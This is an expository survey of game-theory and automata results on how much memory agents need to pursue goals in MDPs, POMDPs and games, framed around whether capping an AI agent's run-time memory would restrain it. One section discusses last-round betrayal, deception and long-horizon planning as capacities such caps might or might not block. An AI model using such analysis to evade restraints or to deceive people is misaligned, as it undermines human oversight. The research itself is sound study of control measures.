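# How much memory an agent needs to pursue a goal, and what limiting its memory rules out

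## What counts as an agent's memory

In game theory and automata theory, an agent's memory is the information about its past that it keeps and can use to choose its next action. Theorists model the agent as a machine that is always in one of a set of internal states, and they count the states, so how much an agent has to remember can be given as a number. Much of this work comes from controller synthesis, the problem of building a controller that achieves a goal in surroundings it does not control. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, traces the problem to the logician Alonzo Church in the 1950s.

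### Worlds as graphs

A robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a bedroom. Doors connect the hall to both rooms, but no door connects the rooms to each other. A graph can represent this world, with a point for each place, called a state, and an arrow for each possible move. The robot starts in the hall and follows one arrow at each step. Theorists usually assume that it runs forever, which suits machines whose work has no natural end. *Strategy Complexity*, an introductory lecture (Vandenhove, 2025), gives web servers and robot vacuums as examples. An objective either sorts the infinite paths through the graph into successes and failures ("reach the kitchen", "never enter the bedroom") or gives each path a payoff, which the agent tries to maximise.

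Suppose the wheels slip on the hall rug, so that one in ten attempts to leave the hall fails. A graph with such probabilities is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The robot may no longer be guaranteed to succeed by any given time, so it aims for the highest probability of success or the highest expected payoff.

If a child also opens and shuts the doors, a state must record which doors are open as well as where the robot is, and the next state depends on the robot, the child and chance together. This model is a stochastic game. Theorists usually assume that the opponent, here the child, does whatever most harms the robot's objective. *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games* (Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2021) defines an MDP as a stochastic game in which one of the two players never has more than one option.

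So far the robot has known exactly where it is. If its only sensor distinguishes tiles from carpet, and the hall and kitchen both have tiles, the sensor cannot distinguish those two rooms. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) model this in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* by grouping the states that a player cannot tell apart into one observation. The player's strategy must then choose the same action after any two pasts that looked the same to the player. In the extreme case, the player is blind and every state gives the same observation. An MDP with hidden states is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent can still infer something about where it might be from its past observations, and theorists call that information its belief.

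### Strategies and memory states

A strategy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after each possible history, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The definition doesn't limit how much of the history the rule may use, and the number of possible rules grows very quickly as histories get longer. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, considers the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play it a hundred times, writing down the number of strategies open to one player would take more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. When play has no end, a strategy may need an infinite list of instructions, and *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) notes that a physical computer cannot in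 general carry out such strategies exactly.

The usual remedy is the Mealy machine. It has a set of memory states, one of which is the initial state, and two rules:

- The action rule takes the current memory state and the current observation, and returns an action.
- The update rule takes the current memory state and what the agent has just observed, and returns the next memory state.

In symbols, if M is the set of memory states, O the set of observations and A the set of actions, the action rule is a function from M × O to A and the update rule a function from M × O to M. The memory state is the only thing that passes from one step to the next. An agent with a single memory state passes on nothing, so it acts on what it observes now, and its strategy is memoryless. (When states are hidden this is a harsher restriction than it sounds. A memoryless robot with the floor sensor must do the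 same thing in the hall as in the kitchen.)

A single memory state can depend on the whole of a long past. In an example from *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, a player acts according to whether it has passed a certain point an odd or an even number of times. Two memory states are enough, however long the game runs, because each visit switches the player's memory from one state to the other.

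Theorists count memory in states, while engineers count it in bits. Storing M memory states takes log2 M bits, so two states take one bit and a million take about twenty. If a theorem shows that an agent in a world of n states needs 2^n memory states, the agent needs n bits, which is very little hardware for a world of modest size. Randour gives an example of how counting states can mislead, a small game in which the agent has to go round a loop N times before moving on, and then start again. As a Mealy machine, the strategy needs N + 1 memory states, one for each value of the count. That looks enormous when N is a million, but a programmer would write the strategy with a single counter.

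The number of memory states an agent needs also depends on what information its update rule can use. *The True Colors of Memory* (Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove, 2022) compares machines that update on the exact move with machines that update only on a label for the move, such as "entered a tiled room". In a given graph, using the exact move can reduce the number of states needed.

For some objectives, no finite number of states is enough. In Vandenhove's example, a running total has to settle at zero. If an opponent can first push the total up for as long as it likes, the agent has to bring it down by exactly the same amount, and a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep track of every possible total.

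A step counter, or clock, gives the agent the number of steps taken so far, and theorists count it separately from other memory. Strictly speaking, it is unlimited memory, because the number grows forever. But the number is the same after all histories of the same length, so it carries no information about what happened in them.

### One bit for two places

In the plain flat described earlier, the robot never slips, there is no child, and the robot sees where it is. The kitchen and the bedroom each lead only back to the hall. The robot's objective is to keep visiting both rooms forever.

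A memoryless strategy that doesn't use randomness must make the same move every time the robot is in the hall. The only moves from there are to the kitchen and to the bedroom, so the robot never reaches one of the two rooms, and every such strategy fails.

Two memory states are enough. Call them "kitchen last" and "bedroom last", and let the robot start in the hall with "kitchen last". The action rule sends it to the bedroom, and on its arrival there the update rule switches the memory to "bedroom last". Back in the hall, the robot sees exactly what it saw before, but the memory state differs, so the action rule now sends it to the kitchen, and the memory switches back. The robot alternates forever on one bit. Randour uses this example, and so do Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, a textbook on the subject. (Tossing a coin in the hall would also work, with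 probability 1.)

Vandenhove notes that the same bit, which records only which of the two places the agent visited last, is enough in any graph, with or without an opponent, as long as the agent can see everything, nothing happens by chance and the objective is achievable. The agent can use the same update rule for every floor plan and needs to change only its action rule.

The bit can also be treated as part of the graph. Pairing each place with each memory state makes "hall, kitchen last" and "hall, bedroom last" separate points. This turns the three-point graph into one with six points, and a memoryless strategy succeeds on the larger graph. Vandenhove describes memory as information added to the graph until memoryless strategies suffice. An agent's need for memory therefore depends on how much of the past the state of the world already shows.

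### Why some goals need memory

It is easy to show that a strategy with two memory states works by writing it down and checking it. Showing that no strategy with less memory works is harder, because the proof must cover every possible machine with less memory. Nearly all proofs of this kind use the same argument.

Suppose the child sets the robot down in either the kitchen or the bedroom. The robot rolls into the hall and must then go back to the room it came from. The two possible histories, kitchen–hall and bedroom–hall, both end with the robot seeing the hall. If its memory were in the same state after both, the action rule would receive the same memory state and the same observation, so it would return the same action, which would be wrong after one of the histories. The memory must therefore be in different states after the two histories, so the robot needs at least two memory states.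 A clock would not help, because the histories are equally long.

Neider (2026), in *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets*, gives the argument for a small game of the same form, where the agent has to repeat the opponent's earlier choice, and then extends it to histories that call for the same action now but different actions later. If the memory is in the same state after two such histories, and the same things happen from then on, the update rule receives the same inputs at every step, so the memory goes through the same states in both cases. If the right actions differ at any later point, the memory must have kept the two histories apart from the start.

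In Neider's larger game the opponent picks one of three openings and then decides which of two junctions the agent will face. Each junction has two exits, and the wrong exit loses. With the exits renamed "left" and "right", the correct moves are these:

| Opening | Correct exit at junction 1 | Correct exit at junction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | left | left |
| B | left | right |
| C | right | right |

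The agent never has more than two options, yet it needs three memory states because A and B require different moves at junction 2, B and C at junction 1, and A and C at both. This example disproves the computer scientist Nathanaël Fijalkow's conjecture that two memory states are always enough in games of this class.

The argument applies to more cases when some states are hidden, because the fewer states an agent can tell apart, the more histories end in the same observation.

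### Counting the pasts that differ

The argument suggests a general way to measure the memory an agent needs, which is to count the pasts it must tell apart. Automata theory has had an exact version since 1957, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Two strings are equivalent if, whenever the same symbols are added to the end of both, the machine should accept both results or reject both. The smallest machine for the job has exactly one state for each class of equivalent strings. For instance, a machine that checks whether a binary number is divisible by three needs three states however long the number is, because it only has to track whether the digits read so far leave a remainder of 0, 1 or 2.

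The same law holds for strategies in repeated games. Neyman considers games in which two or more players have no changing environment to observe and react only to the other players' actions. A strategy's continuation after a given history is everything it would do from there on. The number of different continuations equals the number of states in the smallest machine that carries out the strategy. Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, had already used that number to define a strategy's complexity.

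This determines how much memory a given strategy needs. Many strategies may achieve the same goal, so the memory the goal needs is the minimum over all of them. For example, a robot can keep visiting both rooms forever by alternating between them, which gives it two different continuations in the hall, or by visiting the kitchen twice for every visit to the bedroom, which gives it three.

That minimum can be smaller than the number of distinguishable pasts. Suppose the robot must never enter both the kitchen and the bedroom. Until it fails, it has entered neither room, only the kitchen, or only the bedroom. These three kinds of past differ in what the robot may safely do next. But everything that is safe after a visit to the kitchen is also safe after visiting neither room, so a robot that has visited neither can often behave as if it had already been in the kitchen, and it does not need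 a separate memory state. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, prove that for safety objectives, which require the agent never to let something bad happen, the memory needed in the worst case equals the size of the largest set of pasts in which no past can stand in for another. For the robot, that number is two. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, that nothing happens by chance and that each place has finitely many exits, and it allows a memory state to represent different pasts in different places.

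### Run-time memory and the fixed rule

These counts treat memory as only what changes while the agent runs. The rule that the agent's designer or its training gave it stays fixed, so it isn't counted, however large it is. For example, the robot that alternates between rooms on one bit also has the floor plan, the action rule and the update rule, but none of these count as memory.

The fixed rule can be very large. Randour describes an agent that must reach the centre of a square grid extending d steps in each direction. A table with one instruction per place has (2d + 1)² entries, or 40,401 when d is 100. A short list of questions, such as "is the centre to the left?", can guide the agent on a grid of any size. Both versions are memoryless and count as equal by the standard measure, which Randour considers a gap in the theory.

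This distinction matters to anyone who hopes to restrain an agent by limiting its memory, because an agent with one memory state can still have a perfect map, an encyclopedia and a worked-out response to every situation it can observe. It lacks only the information it would have had to gather since it started running. Once a neural network's training is over, its weights are part of the fixed rule, however much they encode, and run-time memory is what the system carries from one step to the next.

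### Three views and three test cases

Views differ on how much a cap on run-time memory would rule out. One view is that it rules out little, because memoryless strategies are optimal for nearly all of the classical single objectives when the agent sees the full state, as Randour notes. Another is that it rules out a great deal, because hidden information can make memory indispensable. Chatterjee and Doyen found games of partial observation in which a strategy that never uses chance needs a number of memory states that grows as a tower of exponentials. A third view is that the cap hardly matters in practice, since an agent can make up for missing memory by tossing coins, reading a clock or leaving marks in its surroundings.

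The views differ on three capacities that matter for AI safety. Last-round betrayal, in which an agent cooperates until the final round and then defects, seems to require counting the rounds. Neyman shows that bounds on the size of the players' machines can make cooperation stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where unbounded players would always defect. Deception may require an agent to remember what it has told to whom, or it may need only a fixed rule for misreporting what it currently observes. Long-horizon planning may require keeping a plan over hundreds of steps, unless the agent can work out each step afresh from what it currently observes.

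## Goals that need little or no memory when everything is visible

An agent that sees the full state of its world can pursue most standard objectives as well without memory as with it. This is the best evidence for the view that a cap on run-time memory rules out little. A Markov decision process with discounted reward is the simplest case in which to see why.

### Why the current state is enough

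In such a process, the agent collects a reward at each step. A reward that comes t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected total of these discounted rewards.

Suppose the agent has reached state s after a long history. The rewards it has already collected are a fixed amount that no later action can change. The chances of reaching each later state depend only on s and on what the agent does from now on. The discount has shrunk all future rewards by the same factor, so it has no effect on which future is better. Whatever the history was, the agent faces the same choice at s, and the best it can still achieve from there has a value V(s) that satisfies

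V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all states s′.

An agent that picks one maximising action for each state and always takes it is using a memoryless strategy. Applying the equation n times shows that following this strategy for n steps and then acting optimally gets exactly V(s). Everything after step n is worth at most γ^n times a fixed bound, which tends to zero as n grows, so following the strategy forever also gets V(s). For games with an opponent as well as chance, Bouyer and colleagues trace the same result to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley.

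The argument fails if past rewards affect which future is better. Suppose the agent wants to maximize the probability that its total is not negative, instead of its expected total, and must choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble worth +1 or −2 with equal probability. If it is one point up, it should play safe, because the gamble would leave it below zero half the time. It should gamble if it is one point down, because that is its only chance of getting back to zero. The state is the same in both cases, so the agent must remember its score. Bouyer and colleagues show that no single finite memory structure is enough for this goal in all Markov decision processes, although the goal needs no memory when nothing happens by chance.

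### A thousand steps from a table

An agent that sees which square of a maze it is on can reach the exit with a single memory state, even if the exit is a thousand steps from the entrance. Suppose each square is labelled with the number of steps in the shortest route from it to the exit, and a table gives, for every square except the exit, a move to a neighbour whose label is one lower. An agent that starts at the entrance and follows the table reaches the exit in exactly a thousand moves. It never needs to make two different moves from the same square, because a route that visits a square twice contains a loop, and cutting out the loop gives a shorter route.

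The table is also safer than a memorised route. An agent following a list of a thousand moves would need about a thousand memory states to keep its place, and after one slip it would make the remaining moves from the wrong squares. An agent using the table can continue from wherever a slip leaves it, because the table has an entry for that square.

The same holds on graphs where an opponent chooses the move at some places. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard construction for these graphs. A place where the agent moves gets the label i + 1 if at least one move from it leads to a place labelled i or lower. A place where the opponent moves gets that label only if every move from it leads to such a place. Each step then lowers the label whatever the opponent does, and computing all the labels takes time proportional to the number of moves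 in the graph.

### Objectives that never need memory

Reaching a target is one of several objectives for which both players have optimal memoryless strategies, without using randomness, in every finite game where they take turns and see the state. Others are:

- **Parity.** Each move carries a whole number, and the agent wins if the smallest number that comes up infinitely often is even. For example, let visits to the kitchen carry 0, alarms 1 and everything else 2. The agent then wins if it keeps checking the kitchen for as long as the alarm keeps sounding.
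- **Mean payoff.** Each move has a payoff, and the agent maximises its long-run average.
- **Energy.** Each move adds to a running total or takes from it, and the total must never fall below zero.

An agent that controls every move on a finite graph can maximize its mean payoff without memory by going to the reachable loop with the highest average payoff and staying there. Any endless path on a finite graph goes round loops, and switching between a loop that averages 3 per step and one that averages 5 gives an average in between.

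In *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*, Gimbert and Zielonka (2005) found what these objectives have in common. They give each move a colour, so a play produces an infinite sequence of colours. An objective is a ranking of these sequences, and the opponent has the reverse ranking. They proved that both players have optimal memoryless strategies in every finite game without chance exactly when the ranking and its reverse are both monotone and selective.

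A ranking is monotone if the past never reverses the agent's choice between two futures. Gimbert and Zielonka give an example of a ranking that is not monotone, in which the payoff is the highest running average the agent ever reaches. Suppose the agent can choose between the rewards 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …. After four zeros, taking the 2 gives an average of at most 2/5, while the ones bring the average ever closer to 1. After four ones, taking the 2 raises the average to 6/5, while the ones leave it at 1. If both pasts lead to the same fork, the agent has to remember which one happened.

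A ranking is selective if the agent can't gain by mixing behaviours. The robot that must keep visiting both the kitchen and the bedroom doesn't have a selective objective, because it fails if it goes to only one room but succeeds if it alternates.

The exact definitions compare sets of futures. For a set L of finite colour sequences, [L] is the set of infinite sequences whose every beginning is also the beginning of a sequence in L. X ⊑ Y means that for every sequence in X there is one in Y at least as good, and X ⊏ Y means that some sequence in Y is better than everything in X. The conditions range over all finite pasts x and y and all sets M, N and K that a finite automaton can recognise:

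- Monotone: if [xM] ⊏ [xN] for some x, then [yM] ⊑ [yN] for every y.
- Selective: [x(M ∪ N)\*K] ⊑ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK], where the star means any number of pieces, one after another.

Monotony is necessary because, without it, some graph has two histories that reach the same vertex but require different continuations. It is harder to prove that the two conditions are also sufficient.

Gimbert and Zielonka also derived a corollary that is often more useful in practice. If each player has optimal memoryless strategies in all finite games where that player makes every choice, then both players have them in all finite games against each other. One can therefore prove the mean-payoff result by looking at loops in a graph, without considering an opponent. For these objectives, facing an intelligent adversary doesn't increase the memory an agent needs. Bouyer and colleagues note that Gimbert and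 Zielonka extended the corollary to games with chance in an unpublished 2009 paper.

The theorem requires both players to do without memory, but someone who designs or restrains an agent cares mainly about whether the agent needs it. Casares and Ohlmann (2024), in *Positional ω-regular languages*, answered that question for ω-regular objectives, which a finite automaton can check by reading the infinite sequence of colours and applying a parity condition to its own run. Given such an automaton, their method decides in polynomial time whether the agent ever needs memory. An earlier method by Eryk Kopczyński took n^O(n²) time for an automaton with n states, and covered only objectives that don't depend on how a play begins. Casares and Ohlmann also proved that if the agent needs no memory in finite games where it makes every choice, it needs none against an opponent or on an infinite graph.

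### Where memory comes in

Two goals that each need no memory may need some when an agent has to achieve both, as with the two rooms. Newman and Plummer (2026), in *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic*, prove that choosing the goals carefully cannot avoid this. They consider classes of ω-regular objectives that need no memory and are closed under "and", "or", "not" and a few technical operations. No such class contains a non-trivial objective that does not depend on how a play begins, so it cannot include even "visit the kitchen again and again".

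How much memory a combination of goals needs depends heavily on which goals are combined. Bose and colleagues show that an agent that has to visit each of k targets at least once, against an opponent, may need 2^k − 1 memory states, and never needs more. It has to remember which targets it has visited. There are 2^k possible sets, but the full set needs no memory state because the agent then has nothing left to do. For ten targets that is 1,023 states, or ten bits. An opponent trying to keep the agent from at least one target needs at most "k choose k/2" states (with k/2 rounded down), or 252 for ten targets.

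Researchers had suspected that the opponent never needs more than four states when each target consists of at most two places. Neider disproved this with one game in which the opponent needs five states and another in which it needs six, both found with the help of computer search. It is still not known whether some larger fixed number is always enough.

Some combinations of goals need infinite memory. Suppose the robot may stay in a room for as long as it likes. It earns one kitchen point for each step in the kitchen, one bedroom point for each step in the bedroom, and nothing on the two-step trip through the hall between them. Its objective is a long-run average of at least one half for both scores. If it always stays n steps before changing rooms, each score averages n/(2n + 4), which is always below one half. A deterministic machine with finitely many states eventually repeats itself,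 so it keeps spending a fixed share of its time in the hall and falls short. If the robot instead stays one step, then two, then three and so on, the share of time it spends in the hall approaches zero and it achieves the objective exactly, but it has to remember an ever larger number.

The shortfall can be very small, though. With stays of a hundred steps, both averages are 0.49. Finite memory is therefore enough for a near-optimal result here, and a proof that the exact optimum requires infinite memory is weak evidence that a memory cap would keep an agent from achieving anything that matters.

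### Exact counts for Muller objectives

A Muller objective specifies sets of colours, and the agent wins exactly when the colours that come up infinitely often form one of those sets. For example, "visit both rooms forever" is a Muller objective whose only winning set is {kitchen, bedroom}. *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?*, a 1997 paper by Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz, gives the exact number of memory states needed for every Muller objective.

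They read the number off a diagram called the Zielonka tree. The set of all colours is at the top. Below each winning set come its largest losing subsets, and below each losing set its largest winning subsets, until there are no more subsets of the opposite kind. Then one counts from the bottom up:

- A set with nothing below it counts as 1.
- A winning set counts as the sum of the sets directly below it.
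- A losing set counts as the largest of the sets directly below it.

The count at the top is the memory the agent needs. For the two rooms, the top set is winning and has {kitchen} and {bedroom} below it, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 states. *On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* (2022) gives a less obvious example, with colours a, b and c and winning sets {a, b}, {a, c} and {b}. The top set {a, b, c} is losing and has {a, b} and {a, c} below it. {a, b} has only {a} below it, because {b} is winning, so its count is 1. {a, c} has {a} and {c} below it, so its count is 2. Because the top set is losing, its count is the larger of these, so two memory states are enough.

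The rule adds at winning sets because the agent has to stop the play from settling into any of the losing subsets. It does this by forcing a colour from outside each subset in turn, and it needs memory to track which subset comes next. At a losing set, the agent has to keep the play within one of the winning subsets, and which one depends on its position in the graph. Since it can see its position, it can use the same memory states for all the winning subsets.

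By this rule, an agent that must keep visiting k places forever needs k memory states, far fewer than the 2^k − 1 it may need to visit each of k targets once. If it can keep returning to every place, it can visit them in a fixed order. When one visit per target is enough, a move may permanently cut the agent off from some targets, and whether that move is safe depends on which targets it has already visited.

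For every Muller objective, Dziembowski and colleagues also construct a game that no strategy with fewer states can win without making random choices. (An agent that makes random choices can sometimes win with fewer states.) *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) notes that the same number of states is enough to win with probability 1 in games where chance decides some moves.

The number of memory states needed can be large. In another of their games, the opponent names one of n letters at each step, and the agent answers with a number from 1 to n. The agent wins if the highest number it names infinitely often equals the number of different letters that the opponent names infinitely often. Every winning strategy that doesn't use chance needs at least n! memory states. The agent can win by keeping the letters in order of their latest appearance, and n letters have n! possible orders.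 For ten letters that is 3,628,800 states, which take only 22 bits to store.

### One memory for every graph

The bit that records which room the robot visited last works on any floor plan. In *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory*, Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2020) study objectives for which the same memory is enough in every finite graph, with updates that depend only on the colours of the moves. Combinations of several parity conditions have this property, and so does an energy objective with both a lower and an upper bound. Combinations of several energy objectives with only lower bounds don't, because the memory they need grows with the graph.

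Both of Gimbert and Zielonka's results generalise to a memory of this kind. The ranking has to be monotone and selective only among pasts that leave the memory in the same state. If each player has a memory that is enough when playing alone, running the two memories side by side is enough for both when they play each other.

This does not extend to finite memory in general. Suppose an agent wins if a running total grows without limit or returns to zero infinitely often. When the agent plays alone on a given finite graph, it needs only finite memory, because the graph limits the totals it must track. An opponent can remove that limit, and the agent then needs infinite memory, as it does when a running total has to settle at zero.

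ω-regular objectives never cause this trouble. To pursue one, an agent can run the automaton that checks the objective and use the automaton's state as its memory. On the graph that pairs places with automaton states, the objective becomes a parity objective, for which memoryless strategies are enough. Randour reports that he, Patricia Bouyer and Pierre Vandenhove proved the converse. Strategies with finite memory that reads only colours are enough in all graphs, infinite ones included, exactly when the objective is ω-regular. In outline, they combine the agent's memory with the classes of equivalent pasts from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, and the result is a parity automaton that checks the objective. A goal that a finite machine can check is therefore a goal that a finite machine can pursue on every graph where it is achievable, provided the machine sees the state.

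The infinite graphs matter here. Mean payoff needs no memory on finite graphs but infinite memory on some infinite ones, and it is not ω-regular. (In some infinite worlds a step counter can help.)

Nobody knew whether an algorithm could compute the exact number of memory states that an ω-regular objective needs until Casares and Ohlmann (2025) showed, in *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ⁰₂) objectives*, that the problem is in NP. This means that one can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, given suitable evidence. They also proved that the number is the same for finite and infinite graphs and never exceeds the number of states in a deterministic automaton for the objective.

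They also show that if two objectives need k₁ and k₂ states, an agent that may achieve either one needs at most k₁ × k₂ states, provided that for at least one of the objectives, adding moves at the start never turns success into failure. So "reach the kitchen or reach the bedroom" needs one state, since 1 × 1 = 1, whereas "reach both" can need three by the formula of Bose and colleagues. Gimbert and Zielonka's corollary does not extend to objectives that need more than one memory state. For these, an agent may need more states against an opponent than when it plays alone.

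### What the number of states leaves out

The main objection comes from Randour, who has proved several of these theorems. He argues that the number of memory states is a poor measure of how simple a strategy is.

The game in which the agent must go round a loop N times combines an energy objective with a Büchi objective, which requires the agent to do something again and again. For example, a robot might gain one unit of charge for each step it spends at its dock and use N units on each round trip to the far end of the building. It starts with an empty battery, must never run out of charge and must keep making the trip. Staying at the dock forever would satisfy the energy objective, and always leaving the dock at once would satisfy the Büchi objective, so neither objective needs memory on its own.

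To satisfy both, the robot must choose "stay" N times and then "go". If its memory were in the same state at two of these N + 1 decisions, it would repeat the steps between them forever and never leave. So a strategy that fits in a single counter needs N + 1 memory states. The latest-appearance list is similar, and Dziembowski and colleagues already proposed storing it in n small machines that run side by side, one for each position, instead of one machine with n! states.

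A strategy for a maze with no regular pattern may have no description much shorter than its table, whereas a short list of questions can replace the table on Randour's open grid. In larger worlds, the table can be too large to store. In a building with 300 doors, each open or shut, the state has to record every door. A memoryless optimal strategy for reaching the exit exists, but its table would have to cover more than 10^90 states.

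A usable agent would need a compact rule instead, and Randour surveys several candidates, including decision trees, neural networks and ordinary programs. Working out a move from such a rule may take a lot of calculation and scratch space within a single step, neither of which is counted in the theorems.

Randour's objection leaves the theorems intact but changes what they are evidence for. It strengthens the case that a memory cap rules out little, because many of the alarming state counts take only a few dozen bits to store. It also shows that the memoryless results assume the agent has a large enough fixed rule or enough computing power per step. An agent with neither could fail at a long maze even though the maze needs no memory.

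## Goals that need much memory when information is hidden

An agent that sees only part of the state has to infer the rest from earlier observations. This can take anywhere from no memory to more than any computer could hold, and the cases that need the most are the main evidence that limiting memory rules out a great deal.

### Belief and its update

Formally, a POMDP, or Markov decision process with hidden states, consists of finite sets of states, actions and observations, together with a table of probabilities. The entry T(o, q′ | q, a) is the probability that an agent taking action a in state q moves to q′ and observes o. The agent knows the table and its own actions. Its belief b gives each state q a probability b(q), based on the history so far. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, give the standard update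 after action a and observation o:

b′(q′) = [ Σ b(q) · T(o, q′ | q, a) ] / P(o),

where the sum runs over all states q. P(o), the overall probability of observing o, is the total of the bracketed expression over all q′.

Suppose the robot's floor sensor cannot distinguish the hall from the kitchen, but the robot also has a microphone. At each step it hears the fridge with probability 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the hall. It starts with a belief of 0.5 in each room and tries to drive into the kitchen. This works nine times out of ten from the hall, and if the robot is already in the kitchen it stays there, so before it listens, its belief in "kitchen" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. Then it hears nothing. The probability of hearing nothing and being in the kitchen was 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and for the hall it was 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The new belief in "kitchen" is 0.19 / 0.23, or about 0.83.

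The robot can throw away the history once it has the belief. The belief fixes the chances of every future observation and reward, and the next belief depends only on the current one, the action and the new observation. Beliefs therefore behave like the states of a fully visible Markov decision process, and the argument that discounted reward needs no memory there applies to them unchanged. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use the same fact for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the best action depends on the belief and the step number. (Whether an agent that performs well must carry something like a belief is a separate question.)

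A belief can take infinitely many values. If the robot stays where it is and listens, each hum multiplies the odds of "kitchen" by 4 and each silence divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, its belief in "kitchen" is 4^d / (4^d + 1), where d is the number of hums minus the number of silences. Since d can be any whole number, no finite machine can store the exact belief.

If the robot should act as soon as it is 99% sure which room it is in, it acts when d reaches 4 or −4, so until then it only has to tell apart the seven values from −3 to 3.

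When the number of steps is fixed, rounding the agent's beliefs always works. Golowich and colleagues describe the classical method, which replaces the beliefs with a fine grid whose size is exponential in the number of hidden states. Storing a point on this grid takes a modest number of bits, for example 3,000 for a robot with a hundred hidden states that stores each probability to 30 bits. Golowich and colleagues also prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that near-optimal strategies in general have no description of quasi-polynomial length (roughly n^(log n) or a similar expression for a problem of size n). A machine's table of rules describes its strategy, so the number of memory states cannot in general be quasi-polynomial either.

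### What an opponent adds

Chatterjee and Doyen study games in which the agent must reach a target against an opponent, chance decides some moves, and one or both players may be unable to see the full state of the game. They ask when the agent can win almost surely (with probability 1) or positively (with probability above 0), and how much memory it needs to do so.

They distinguish three kinds of strategy. A pure strategy never uses chance. The other two do, and they differ in whether the agent sees which action it took. It may not see this if, for example, an outside device draws the action without reporting it.

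In this work, "belief" means the set of states the agent could be in, without probabilities. A game with n states has at most 2^n such sets. The table gives the number of memory states the agent needs in the worst case. "Tower" stands for a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows with the size of the game.

| Who sees everything | How the agent must win | Chance, own actions visible | Chance, own actions hidden | Pure |
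|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the opponent | Positively | One | One | Exponential, belief not enough |
| Only the opponent | Almost surely | Exponential, belief enough | Exponential, belief not enough | Exponential, belief not enough |
| Only the agent | Positively | One | One | Tower |
| Only the agent | Almost surely | One | One | Tower |
| Neither | Positively | One | One | At least a tower, but finite |
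| Neither | Almost surely | Exponential, belief enough | At least a tower, but finite | At least a tower, but finite |

Many entries drop to a single memory state when the agent may use chance, because an opponent cannot predict a random choice.

### Why the set of possible states can be too little

Chatterjee and Doyen use a small game to show that a pure strategy may need to remember more than the set of states the game could be in. The opponent secretly picks one of two states, and the agent sees nothing until it reaches the target. The same problem arises if a child secretly decides whether a jammed door opens only when a robot pushes it or only when the robot pulls it, and the right action works half the time.

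However often the robot fails, both kinds of door remain possible, so the set of possibilities never changes. A pure strategy based only on this set therefore repeats the same action forever. If it pushes, the child picks the door that needs pulling, and the robot never opens it. Alternating between pushing and pulling opens the door with probability 1, but the robot has to remember which it tried last, which the set doesn't record.

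If chance had chosen the door with equal odds, the probability of a "push" door would reflect a failed push by falling from 1/2 to 1/3, and the robot would know to pull next. When an opponent chooses the door, the robot has no initial probability to update.

The agent can fix this by keeping a second set alongside the first. The second set lists the possible states from which the agent has not yet tried to reach the target. At the door, both kinds of door start on the list. Pushing removes "push", pulling removes "pull", and the list then refills. Each time the list empties, the agent has had some fixed minimum chance of success whatever state it was really in, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

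The agent now records each state of the game as impossible, possible, or possible and still needing an attempt. This takes at most 3^n memory states for a game with n states, or 159 bits when n is 100.

### Where towers of exponentials come from

The towers appear when the agent sees everything and the opponent is partly blind. The agent can win from more states in this position, but its winning strategies are much harder to carry out because they exploit what the opponent hasn't seen.

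In one of the games, roughly, the agent must make n moves, each left or right, to reach the target, and the opponent sends it back to the start by guessing any of them correctly. The opponent knows the agent's strategy, so it can predict the moves of a pure strategy unless they depend on something hidden from the opponent. Before the moves begin, chance produces one of two events that only the agent can tell apart, and the agent can repeat this random draw as often as it likes.

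The agent generates n random bits, memorises them and uses one for each move. The opponent cannot tell the 2^n possible sequences apart. Each of its guesses defeats half of the remaining sequences, so one survives all n guesses and the agent wins with positive probability. The agent needs 2^n memory states, or n bits.

The tower comes from a larger game in which the agent must build up several such supplies and finish with at least one unit of each. Adding one unit to a supply halves all the supplies built before it, and the final move halves every supply. The last supply must therefore reach 2. Building it takes two additions, so the supply before it must first reach 2 × 2² = 8. Building that one takes eight additions, so the one before it must reach 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048. The one before that must reach 2,048 × 2^2048, or 2^2059, a number with 620 digits.

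A fifth supply would have to distinguish so many histories that recording which one occurred would take more than 2^2059 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Counting bits instead of states removes only one level from the tower of exponents.

The agent may also have to remember what the opponent knows. In another of their examples, the opponent is blind, and its first action leaves it unsure either between places 1 and 2 or between places 2 and 3. The agent sees everything and can be in place 2 in both cases, but it needs a different move in each to keep the opponent unsure.

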